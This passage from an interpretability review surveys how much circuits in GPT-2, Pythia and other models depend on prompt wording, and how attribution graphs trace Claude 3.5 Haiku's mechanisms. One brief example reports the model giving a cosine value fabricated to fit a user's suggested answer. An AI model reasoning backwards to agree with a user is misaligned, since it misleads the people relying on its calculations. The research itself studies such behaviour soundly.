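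The main test replaced the circuit's activations with those from the partner sentence. The model's average preference for the original verb, measured as a difference in log probability, was 3.48 on the original sentence and −3.48 on its partner. The swap moved it from 3.48 to −2.29, 83% of the way to the partner's value. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number, so the circuit is only part of the mechanism. The researchers also selected some of the neurons by hand.

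They found the circuit on sentences with a phrase like "to the cabinet" between subject and verb, then repeated the swap on other text.

| Test sentences | Share of the way moved |
|---|---|
| Original type | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor …" | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked …" | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 78% |
| Natural sentences from WikiText | 82% |
| New subject nouns | 82% |
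| New verbs | 85% |
| Extra adjectives or an opening phrase | 81–88% |
| An adverb just before the verb | 42% |

Adding the adverb is the only change that breaks the circuit. After "The guard near the doctors often", the model prefers the right verb as strongly as before, but the swap no longer reverses that preference. Other parts of the model must therefore handle much of the agreement. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons at the last position work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, the earlier part of the circuit may still work, with different neurons using its output. They propose checking this by keeping the earlier part fixed and searching for those neurons.

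## Circuits that depend on the wording of the prompt

Yao and colleagues tested their agreement circuit on reworded sentences and found that it held for most of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this kind of test isn't yet standard. Most circuits are found using prompts built from templates, and nobody knows how far they hold on other prompts.

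Templates are useful because they keep the second name at the same position in every prompt. Researchers can then replace a head's output at that position with its average across prompts. If the position varied, the average would mix outputs at names with outputs at verbs and prepositions. A template also makes it easy to write a corrupted prompt that differs from the original in a single word.

Researchers usually find a circuit and test it using the same sentence templates. The test prompts contain new names and places, but in the same positions. Suppose a model detects a repeated name only when the two occurrences are a certain number of words apart. If every test prompt keeps that distance, the circuit will get a high faithfulness score and researchers will miss the restriction.

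### Repeating the right name

Wang and colleagues' IOI procedure discards any name that occurs twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) presents prompts on which this procedure should fail. One variant, DoubleIO, inserts "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives something away. Both names now occur twice, so the procedure cannot choose between them. TripleIO also adds "Mary sat on a bench". "Mary" then occurs three times and "John" only twice, so a circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John".

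GPT-2 small does fairly well on such prompts, as Wang and colleagues had found when they repeated both names. More surprisingly, Nainani and colleagues found that the published circuit also got the right answer when they ablated everything outside it.

They call the reason "S2 hacking", after the usual label for the second mention of the subject, and it is an artefact of ablation. The published circuit includes the repetition-detecting heads only at the second "John", so ablating everything else also removes what those heads write at the second "Mary". That output signals that "Mary" is also a repeat, and it should have interfered with the circuit. Without it, the circuit discards "John" as usual and succeeds.

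The full model does receive that information, so Nainani and colleagues also looked for the circuits it uses on the two variants. These circuits reused every head of the original circuit and added only 10 or 20 edges. The researchers conclude that circuits may be more flexible and general than previously thought.

This is more reassuring about which heads are involved than about the explanation of what they do. The model uses the same heads on prompts where "discard the repeated name" gives no answer or the wrong one, so that rule describes what they do on only one kind of sentence. The variants are also fairly mild, since they only add sentences between the original opening and ending.

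### Agreement prompts that fall into two groups

Wu and colleagues found much larger differences in subject-verb agreement. They took 1,000 prompts from an existing dataset with 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt, whereas most searches average each edge's score over all prompts. They then compared the circuits in pairs.

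The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also varied with the template on the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. The greater-than circuits, however, mostly varied gradually instead of forming separate groups.

A circuit found on one template can even favor the wrong verb form on another. After "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 small gives the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, and the circuit found on that prompt gives it 0.07 more. On the same prompt, the circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" gives the wrong form 0.22 more. The reverse swap does much less harm. On the senators prompt, the circuit from the teachers prompt gives the right form 0.26 more probability, compared with 0.35 more in the full model.

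People can word a task in countless ways, and no study can cover them all. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, and that nobody can reliably predict what steering a circuit will do on an unseen template. They see the models' use of several methods for one task as a shortcoming, because a person can handle all these wordings with one method, and a model that did the same would have compressed its training data better.

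Earlier work had shown that a transformer with most of its weights fixed at zero has smaller circuits, so this kind of sparse training might also force a model to use one circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on small models of computer code, with two tasks: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and telling what follows "else" from what follows "elif". When they compared the sparse and dense models with the most similar overall performance, the average overlap between templates was no higher in the sparse model. It was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the dense one on the quotation marks, and 0.39 in both on the other task.

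Making the sparse models even sparser raised the overlap on quotation marks from 0.31 to 0.34, but it raised the overlap between the two tasks by a similar amount. Both may have risen simply because the models had fewer weights available, so each weight was used for more purposes.

The near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small may come from where the noun that determines the verb appears in the prompt. "The teachers the parent" ends with that noun, so the MLPs at the last position can read its number directly. In the senators prompt, an attention head has to carry the number from "senators" to "and". Six of the 15 frames end with the deciding noun, and nine have it earlier. Even a single algorithm would need an extra step for those nine, which could produce two groups. This can't explain the IOI results, because every IOI prompt requires the model to move a name to the last position.

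### Variants of one task

When Rai and colleagues ran the search on a mix of arithmetic and questions about which object is in which box, it returned one circuit that was faithful to both tasks. The search had mostly pooled the circuits found on the separate tasks, which together contained 98% of the new circuit's edges. Across all the mixtures they tried, this share was between 88% and 99%.

The same thing could happen unnoticed within a single task. To test this, the researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing either the complexity (two or three people in an IOI sentence), the syntax (active or passive) or the subject matter (names or single letters). They found a circuit for each variant, then tested it on the other variants of the same kind. They counted a transfer as failed only if the circuit did worse than the test variant's own circuit by more than measurement noise. The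 table gives the results for 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. This is only weak evidence against the idea of a task circuit, because the 86 pairs that transfer in only one direction are ambiguous. One mechanism may contain the other, as when a circuit for adding three numbers also works for adding two, but a circuit for adding two doesn't work for three. Or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts. Only the seven pairs with no transfer are strong evidence of separate mechanisms, and all seven involve IOI or boxes.

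In the box task, also known as entity binding, the circuit depends on which object in the list the question asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, a drop that a study of only the first object would have missed. The circuits changed gradually along the list. Those for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined edges, while those for the first and eighth shared 41%. This fits the finding by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that models rely on position and other cues to different degrees along a list.

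The overlap between two circuits is a weak predictor of whether they transfer. Median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (0.55), and lower for pairs that didn't transfer at all (0.45).

### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before searching for a circuit, so that the search doesn't average over different mechanisms. Their version has four steps:

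1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each set to 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering method to put prompts with similar numbers together.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

On a mixture of IOI prompts and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, this method produced seven clusters without access to the task labels, and no cluster contained prompts from both tasks. The circuits from the IOI clusters were faithful on IOI prompts and scored near zero on the repeated sequences, while the circuits from the sequence clusters showed the opposite pattern. Random splits of the same data produced circuits that were all moderately faithful on both tasks.

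The method also did well on the seven pairs of variants with no transfer. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the box prompts landed in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them. But random splits also showed a boundary in two of the seven, and for the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than a random split. The researchers told the method how many clusters to make in these tests.

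So grouping seems to help more with stark differences than with subtle ones. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses, since someone still has to work out what the prompts in each cluster have in common. The scores also come from EAP-IG, so any errors in that method carry over to the clusters.

### One circuit per prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, go further and trace a separate circuit for each prompt, using neither corrupted prompts nor averages. Their method, ACC++, looks for the reason an attention head attends where it does. The match score between positions d and s is

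x_d · Ω x_s = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, each with a strength σ_k. An earlier component can affect the head's attention by writing along one of these directions, and Franco and colleagues call such a contribution a signal. The program removes the most influential signals until the attention weight drops below a threshold. Then it does the same for the heads that sent them, and works backwards through the model.

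On IOI, the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clusters, one for prompts that name the right person first, as in "Mary and John", and one for prompts that name the right person second. The rest of the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many small clusters that followed the rest of the wording rather than the order of the names.

The two clusters in GPT-2 small both use head 9.9, one of the name movers, but the signals that reach it point in partly opposite directions. Franco and colleagues had a language model write short descriptions of the signals. In "Jack and Kelly", where "Kelly" is the correct answer, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 detects that mark. When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 depends on vaguer cues about parallel structure.

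Franco and colleagues take this as evidence of two mechanisms, but it may partly be one mechanism with two settings. Wang and colleagues had already found that the inhibition heads mainly signal which position the name movers should avoid, and that position depends on the name order. A signal to avoid the first name on some prompts and the second on others could well point in opposite directions. The descriptions of the signals do favour two mechanisms, because only one order has a clear "second item" signal. But Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed their interpretability test. Their tracing also doesn't continue back through the MLPs.

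Translating the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese gave the same mixture of shared heads and different signals. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Differences between circuits correlated with differences in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

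### How much comes from the search

Circuit searches are noisy, so they can return different circuits for two wordings of a prompt even if the model treats both alike. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes an IOI prompt on which EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small. The same search on randomly chosen paraphrases found small circuits that worked well on the original prompt, so the model evidently had a usable circuit that the first search missed.

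Wu and colleagues traced some of the noise to EAP-IG multiplying the average gradient by the total change in an edge's activation. Suppose the corrupted prompt turns into the clean one in two steps. In the first, the gradient is 1 but the activation doesn't change. In the second, the activation rises by 4 but the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, although it had no effect at either step. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient by the change within each step and then adds the products, so the score is 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0.

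Circuits found with CEAP on different samples of the same kind of prompt overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. But CEAP also revealed the two groups of agreement templates. Since circuits within each group were similar, random noise can't explain why circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common.

A faithfulness score for a single prompt can be misleading because it divides the circuit's change in preference between the corrupted and clean prompts by the full model's change, which may be close to zero. If the full model's preference changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's changes by 0.21, the circuit's faithfulness is 21, even though the two changes differ by just 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extremely bad scores arose this way.

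The circuit that a search finds can also depend on the corrupted prompts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched for circuits in Gemma-2-2B by comparing a fixed set of prompts with several sets of contrasting text. In one task, changing only the contrasting text cut the edge overlap between the circuits to as little as 0.07. Yet steering vectors built from these circuits pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60, and had similar effects on the model. So circuits that share very few edges can still capture much the same thing.

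Some rewordings hardly change the circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text. When the researchers reworded the rating instruction for one task on Qwen2.5-7B, the old and new circuits had an edge overlap of 74.9%. Two circuits from separate halves of the original data overlapped by 65% to 70%, so the new wording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of the data did. However, these rewordings changed only the instruction, which is a much smaller change than moving the noun a verb must agree with.

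In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to make the search insensitive to wording. They write five paraphrases of each prompt, average the gradients over them, and look for directions that recur across 100 prompts. The method needs no corrupted versions of the prompts, and on GPT-2 small it ranked heads about as well as the EAP-IG family. Its top ten heads for IOI were all in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

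Zhang and colleagues treat whatever differs between paraphrases as noise and average it away, which is nearly the opposite of what Rai and colleagues recommend. Averaging makes sense if the model has one mechanism and the wording only disturbs the measurements. If the model has a separate mechanism for each wording, the average will keep only what those mechanisms share and could miss the parts that produce the answer on any one prompt.

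### Arithmetic in numerals and in words

Checking whether these differences predict what the model gets right is a better test of whether they are real. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model got the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For example, "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals".

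For each model and format, they swapped plus and minus in each problem and found the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's preference for its original answer over its answer to the swapped problem. They used the model's own answers because a search based on the correct answers would be misleading where the model is usually wrong. The table gives the median accuracy and the average overlap with the numeral circuit.

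| Format | Accuracy | Overlap with numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models with more overlap also did better. The correlation across models was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result could have been chance. The pattern also held for individual problems. A model almost always got a problem in words wrong when it hardly used its numeral circuit, and was more likely to be right when it did use the circuit, though it still often failed. Patching the neurons' activations directly gave the same result, so the result doesn't come from the approximation used in the search.

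Circuits from any format, not just numerals, predicted success in the others, provided de Varda and colleagues balanced the problems by accuracy. Circuits from numeral problems that the model couldn't solve didn't predict success in the other formats. Success seems to depend on whether a new problem engages neurons that already work on another format.

In Llama-3.1-8B, circuit use explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness on English problems, about the same as the model's uncertainty over its next token (11.9%). On Spanish problems, uncertainty explained 20.4% and circuit use 5.3%. Circuit use still added information in all three languages, and it did at least as well as classifiers trained to predict correctness. De Varda and colleagues have no theory of why circuit use predicts correctness, and they don't know what the shared neurons compute.

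Still, at least some of the wording dependence must be in the models, because it predicts which problems they solve, and noise in the search shouldn't do that. Whether it counts as a fault depends on the task. On IOI and agreement, models often give the right answer whichever components they use, so the variation is mainly a problem for people who want one explanation or a dependable way to steer the model. In arithmetic, it is associated with wrong answers.

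The datasets are the easiest part to fix. Researchers can find a circuit on some sentence frames and test it on others, and they can vary one feature of the frames at a time. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they could compare only frames in which the noun that determines the verb's form is the same distance from the end of the prompt. If the circuits still fell into two groups with almost no overlap, that would be much stronger evidence that the model has two ways of making a verb agree.

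## Which mechanisms reappear in production models

Most of the case studies used models that anyone can download, such as GPT-2 and Pythia. The main evidence about a production model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines about ten of its behaviours, from naming state capitals to writing rhymes. The paper describes the model in terms of features instead of heads and neurons, so comparisons with the earlier motifs are approximate.

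### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces how a model came to predict one token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
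2. They run the model on the prompt and freeze its attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had on that run.
3. They add error nodes, which hold whatever part of the MLPs' outputs the transcoder failed to reproduce.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the output, then prune the parts of the graph with little influence on the predicted token.
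5. They sort the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".
6. They turn some of these groups up or down in the real model, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to a feature t is a simple sum:

h_t = Σ_s a_s · w_st

Here a_s is the activity of an earlier node s, and w_st is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. Each term in the sum is the value of one edge in the graph. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 to "say Austin", the edge between them has a value of 1.5.

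Pruning also has to count indirect influence. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply along every path. Suppose "say Austin" supplies 0.5 of the input to the output "Austin", and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "say Austin". That path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.2, and a direct edge of 0.1 would raise the total to 0.3. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence over all paths is

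B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning by this measure typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten but reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%.

The error nodes make the graph add up to the model's real output, but they don't ensure that the transcoder works the way the MLPs do. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a smaller research model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs and no error correction, it gave the same top token as the original on only half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts where the model was very confident, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text. The graphs predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating the first. But predictions got much worse for features many layers after the intervention.

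### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features. The other route is a memorised link between the two cities, which appears in the graph as direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

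Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route by inhibiting each group of features. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals, but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. When they switched off the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests because the later part of the circuit had to apply the request for a capital to a state that nothing in the prompt pointed to. Request-patching in Pythia works on the same principle, except that the researchers transplanted the request and kept the context.

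The interventions were strong, though. To inhibit a group, the researchers set its features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which goes further than ablation. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required an even stronger intervention.

Several groups have since built graphs for open models. In their August 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model, also activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features when it completes a similar sentence, and has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. In Llama 3.2 1B, features that mark the ends of clauses help determine how the model reads "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Intervening on those features changes the continuation. The review describes the mechanisms in small models as generally less exciting than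 those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How the old motifs match up

The table pairs the main motifs from the case studies with their nearest counterparts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and gives a rough judgement of how close each match is. The evidence on attention heads comes from later work because the original graphs do not explain attention.

| Motif in the case studies | Nearest counterpart in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strength of match |
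|---|---|---|
| Induction and previous token heads | Heads that complete a repeated name, such as "Aunt Sally" | Strong, though the heads match meanings as well as tokens |
| Mover heads | Heads that fetch the letter of the correct option | Strong for multiple choice; little evidence on other tasks |
| Inhibition heads | Pairs of features that lower a head's attention to a token | Weak: nobody has shown that they steer mover heads |
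| Copy suppression | Late features that lower the score of the likely next token | Partial: the token need not appear in the prompt |
| Backup heads | Parallel paths; suspected compensation among attention heads | Weak: the paths are all active at once, and the compensation is barely tested |
| Facts as a sum of partial answers | Separate paths for the person and for the kind of answer | Strong |
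| Heuristic ensembles | Separate paths for the size and last digit of a sum | Strong, unless the transcoder created the separation |
| None | Rhyme words chosen before the line begins | New |

### Parallel paths

Lindsey and colleagues call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception", because the model used several paths to the answer on almost every prompt they examined. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model reaches "basketball" by two paths. One depends on features for Jordan. The word "sport" triggers the other, which promotes sports in general. Chughtai and colleagues had already found much the same arrangement in Pythia-2.8b.

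The smaller research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has a similar pair of paths. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" group greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but had comparatively little effect on the other group. This is good evidence that both paths matter and are fairly independent.

Parallel paths sometimes combine only at the output. One prompt contained words whose first letters spelled "bomb", with an instruction to put the letters together. Separate features each promoted their own part of the word, and their effects added up at the output, but the graph contained no step where the model combined the letters into the idea of a bomb. The model wrote the word and began to comply before it refused.

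These paths are a different kind of redundancy from the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin contributes even when nothing is ablated. An attribution graph shows only active features, so a dormant backup would not appear in it.

The nearest thing to self-repair comes from a later study, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing a repeated name, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its attention heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads had been compensating, as in the Hydra effect, but left a closer look for future work.

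### Counting patterns in 99 graphs

The path from Texas to "Austin" is an example of a feedforward loop, a term from biology for a pattern in which A affects C both directly and through B. Biologists call such small wiring patterns network motifs. They count each pattern in a real network and compare the count with those in randomised versions of it:

Z = (real count − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

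One researcher applied this test to 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. The graphs have 24 to 433 nodes and cover tasks such as arithmetic, code, factual recall and safety. For each graph, the researcher made 1,000 random versions in which every node kept the same number of incoming and outgoing edges.

Feedforward loops were more common than expected in all 99 graphs, with an average Z-score of 25.7. Simple chains, from A to B to C, were more common than expected in 97% of them, with an average Z-score of 19.8. The overall profile was similar for every kind of task, though the strength of most individual patterns varied. On one prompt, the profile was also similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B.

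The comparison seems flawed, however. Edges in an attribution graph always run from earlier nodes to later ones, so the graph can't contain cycles or two-way links. The random graphs were supposed to follow the same rule, which would have ruled out cycles in them too. Yet cycles were strongly depleted in 98% of the real graphs relative to the random ones, so some of the random graphs must have contained them.

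In a graph without cycles, any three nodes that are all connected to one another form a feedforward loop. If each edge's direction were random, a quarter of these triangles would be cycles instead. Some of the excess of feedforward loops in the main result could therefore arise simply because information flows forwards through a transformer.

The type of transcoder also affects which pattern ranks first. In graphs from ordinary transcoders, which imitate one layer at a time, feedforward loops ranked first on all 21 prompts. With cross-layer transcoders, chains narrowly ranked first on 13 of the 21. The counts are consistent with the impression that shortcuts are common, but they add little evidence about why models have them.

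### Late suppression and default refusals

In many of the graphs, late features activate just before a certain token and lower that token's score. One lowers the score of "Austin" in the Dallas prompt. Another lowers the score of "rabbit" at the end of a rhyming line but raises the scores of "ra" and "bit".

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know exactly what the features do or why they are prominent only in late layers. The effect resembles copy suppression, except that neither "Austin" nor "rabbit" had appeared before the model predicted it. The features are closer to the suppressing neurons that researchers found in the last layers of GPT-2 medium and other open models.

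Another kind of suppression determines whether the model answers at all. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. In the graph, this response comes from "can't answer" features, which receive input from features that are active in any conversation with a user. A second group of features, for unknown names, receives input from features for first names in general. By default, therefore, the model declines to answer and treats a name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

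When a name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, its features activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting those features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it respond with words such as "Hypothetical".

A familiar name can also suppress the refusal when the model can't answer correctly. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

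Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to cause a refusal, and the interventions that did work were much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same features can respond to things other than ignorance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary study in which a system prompt told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student. The model then said it didn't know the square root of 27, though it answered correctly without the system prompt. Features for role-playing as a child strengthened the "I don't know" features. A feature for difficult problems also contributed. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered even with the system prompt, and activating it made a refusal more likely.

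This arrangement only loosely resembles the inhibition heads in IOI. Both weaken a competing response, but inhibition heads do so by changing which positions later heads attend to. In the Jordan prompt, one group of features inhibits another group that would have suppressed the answer. A similar mechanism makes English the model's default language. Features for English quotation marks inhibit features that would have lowered the score of an English answer.

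### Fetching information and storing it on punctuation

In most of the pruned graphs, the last position has important features in every layer, but earlier positions have them mostly in the early layers. This suggests that attention retrieves the necessary information early on, and that most of the remaining computation happens at the last position.

Arithmetic in GPT-J follows the same order, with attention heads moving the numbers before the MLPs combine them. IOI in GPT-2 small doesn't, because its name movers come late, in layers 9 and 10 of 12. This difference may come more from the choice of examples than from the models. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on prompts where attention isn't the most interesting part of the computation, which would exclude tasks like IOI.

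Claude 3.5 Haiku often stores important information on punctuation and line breaks. After a harmful request, "harmful request" features are often active on the line breaks before the model's reply. Earlier studies of other models found information about sentiment on commas, and about dates on the full stops after headlines. The graphs don't show why attention uses these tokens. One guess is that a line break may be a convenient place to keep a summary, because it has little meaning of its own and later tokens can all attend to it.

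The same feature is also often active at several neighbouring positions, usually with similar connections at each. Ablating it at just one position might therefore have little effect, even if the information it represents is very important.

### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets using a mechanism unlike any in the case studies. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to compose the line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end.

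When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end the line with "habit". The same kind of intervention at any other position had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote a different phrase that suited "habit".

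The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, often by restructuring the whole line. This is strong evidence that the features help determine a word several tokens later. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model wasn't planning or the transcoder failed to capture it.

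Most case studies couldn't have found this mechanism, because their templates stop just before a single-token answer. They also couldn't have found another example, in which the model worked backwards from an answer the user suggested. The problem required multiplying a cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, so it gave the value as 0.8, which is what the suggested answer required. In the graph, the 0.8 traced back to the user's 4.

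Some of the features also work across languages. Lindsey and colleagues prompted a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and classed 27 features as multilingual. Twenty of them were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. This goes further than the overlap between languages that Franco and colleagues found in mGPT, because it shows that features taken from one language work in the others.

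### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't answer a question that many of the case studies set out to answer, which is why a model attends to one word instead of another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show the induction head that attended to that word.

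These graphs would show even less of the IOI circuit. A mover head would appear as an edge from "Mary" to the output. The inhibition heads would almost disappear, because their main effect is to change where the movers attend, which the method treats as fixed. So the lack of clear inhibition heads in these graphs is no evidence that the model lacks them.

Features can also matter by being inactive. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but a graph normally includes only active ones. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing a known name with an unknown one. Without such a comparison, the relevant features are hard to find among the tens of millions that are inactive on any prompt.

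The error nodes can hide nearly all of the model's computation on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, and combining several is difficult because the features are often too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and expected to find a feature for saying that word, but no feature was active on all twelve. Cross-layer transcoders can also hide steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed the two ideas reinforcing each other through several layers. The cross-layer version moved the Copenhagen features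 into the first layer and did not show this reinforcement.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. These examples are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they don't show how often the model uses them.

### Tracing why a head attends

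In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues added attention to the graphs. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, a head's match score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features miss:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j · (f_i · W_QK g_j) + …

Here a_i and f_i are the strength and direction of a feature at the attending position, b_j and g_j are those of a feature at a position it may attend to, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. If the two features have strengths of 2 and 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. A negative term lowers the score, so the head attends less to that position.

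The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. This would be impractical with transcoder features many layers apart, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge spans at most one layer of heads. But the effects of the MLPs are then no longer simple sums, so the graphs may be harder to interpret.

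On the Aunt Sally prompt, the model uses the two steps known from smaller models. Some heads first copy information about "Aunt" onto "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" from what these heads could match made the model suggest common names for aunts instead of "Sally". Even the first step depends on meaning, because the heads mainly match first names with the titles before them, whereas a simple previous token head would attend one token back regardless of meaning.

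The multiple-choice result is the closest match to a mover head. When the model is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, "correct answer" features are active on that option. Certain heads attend to these features and copy the letter. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed. It is still unclear how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes block the trace.

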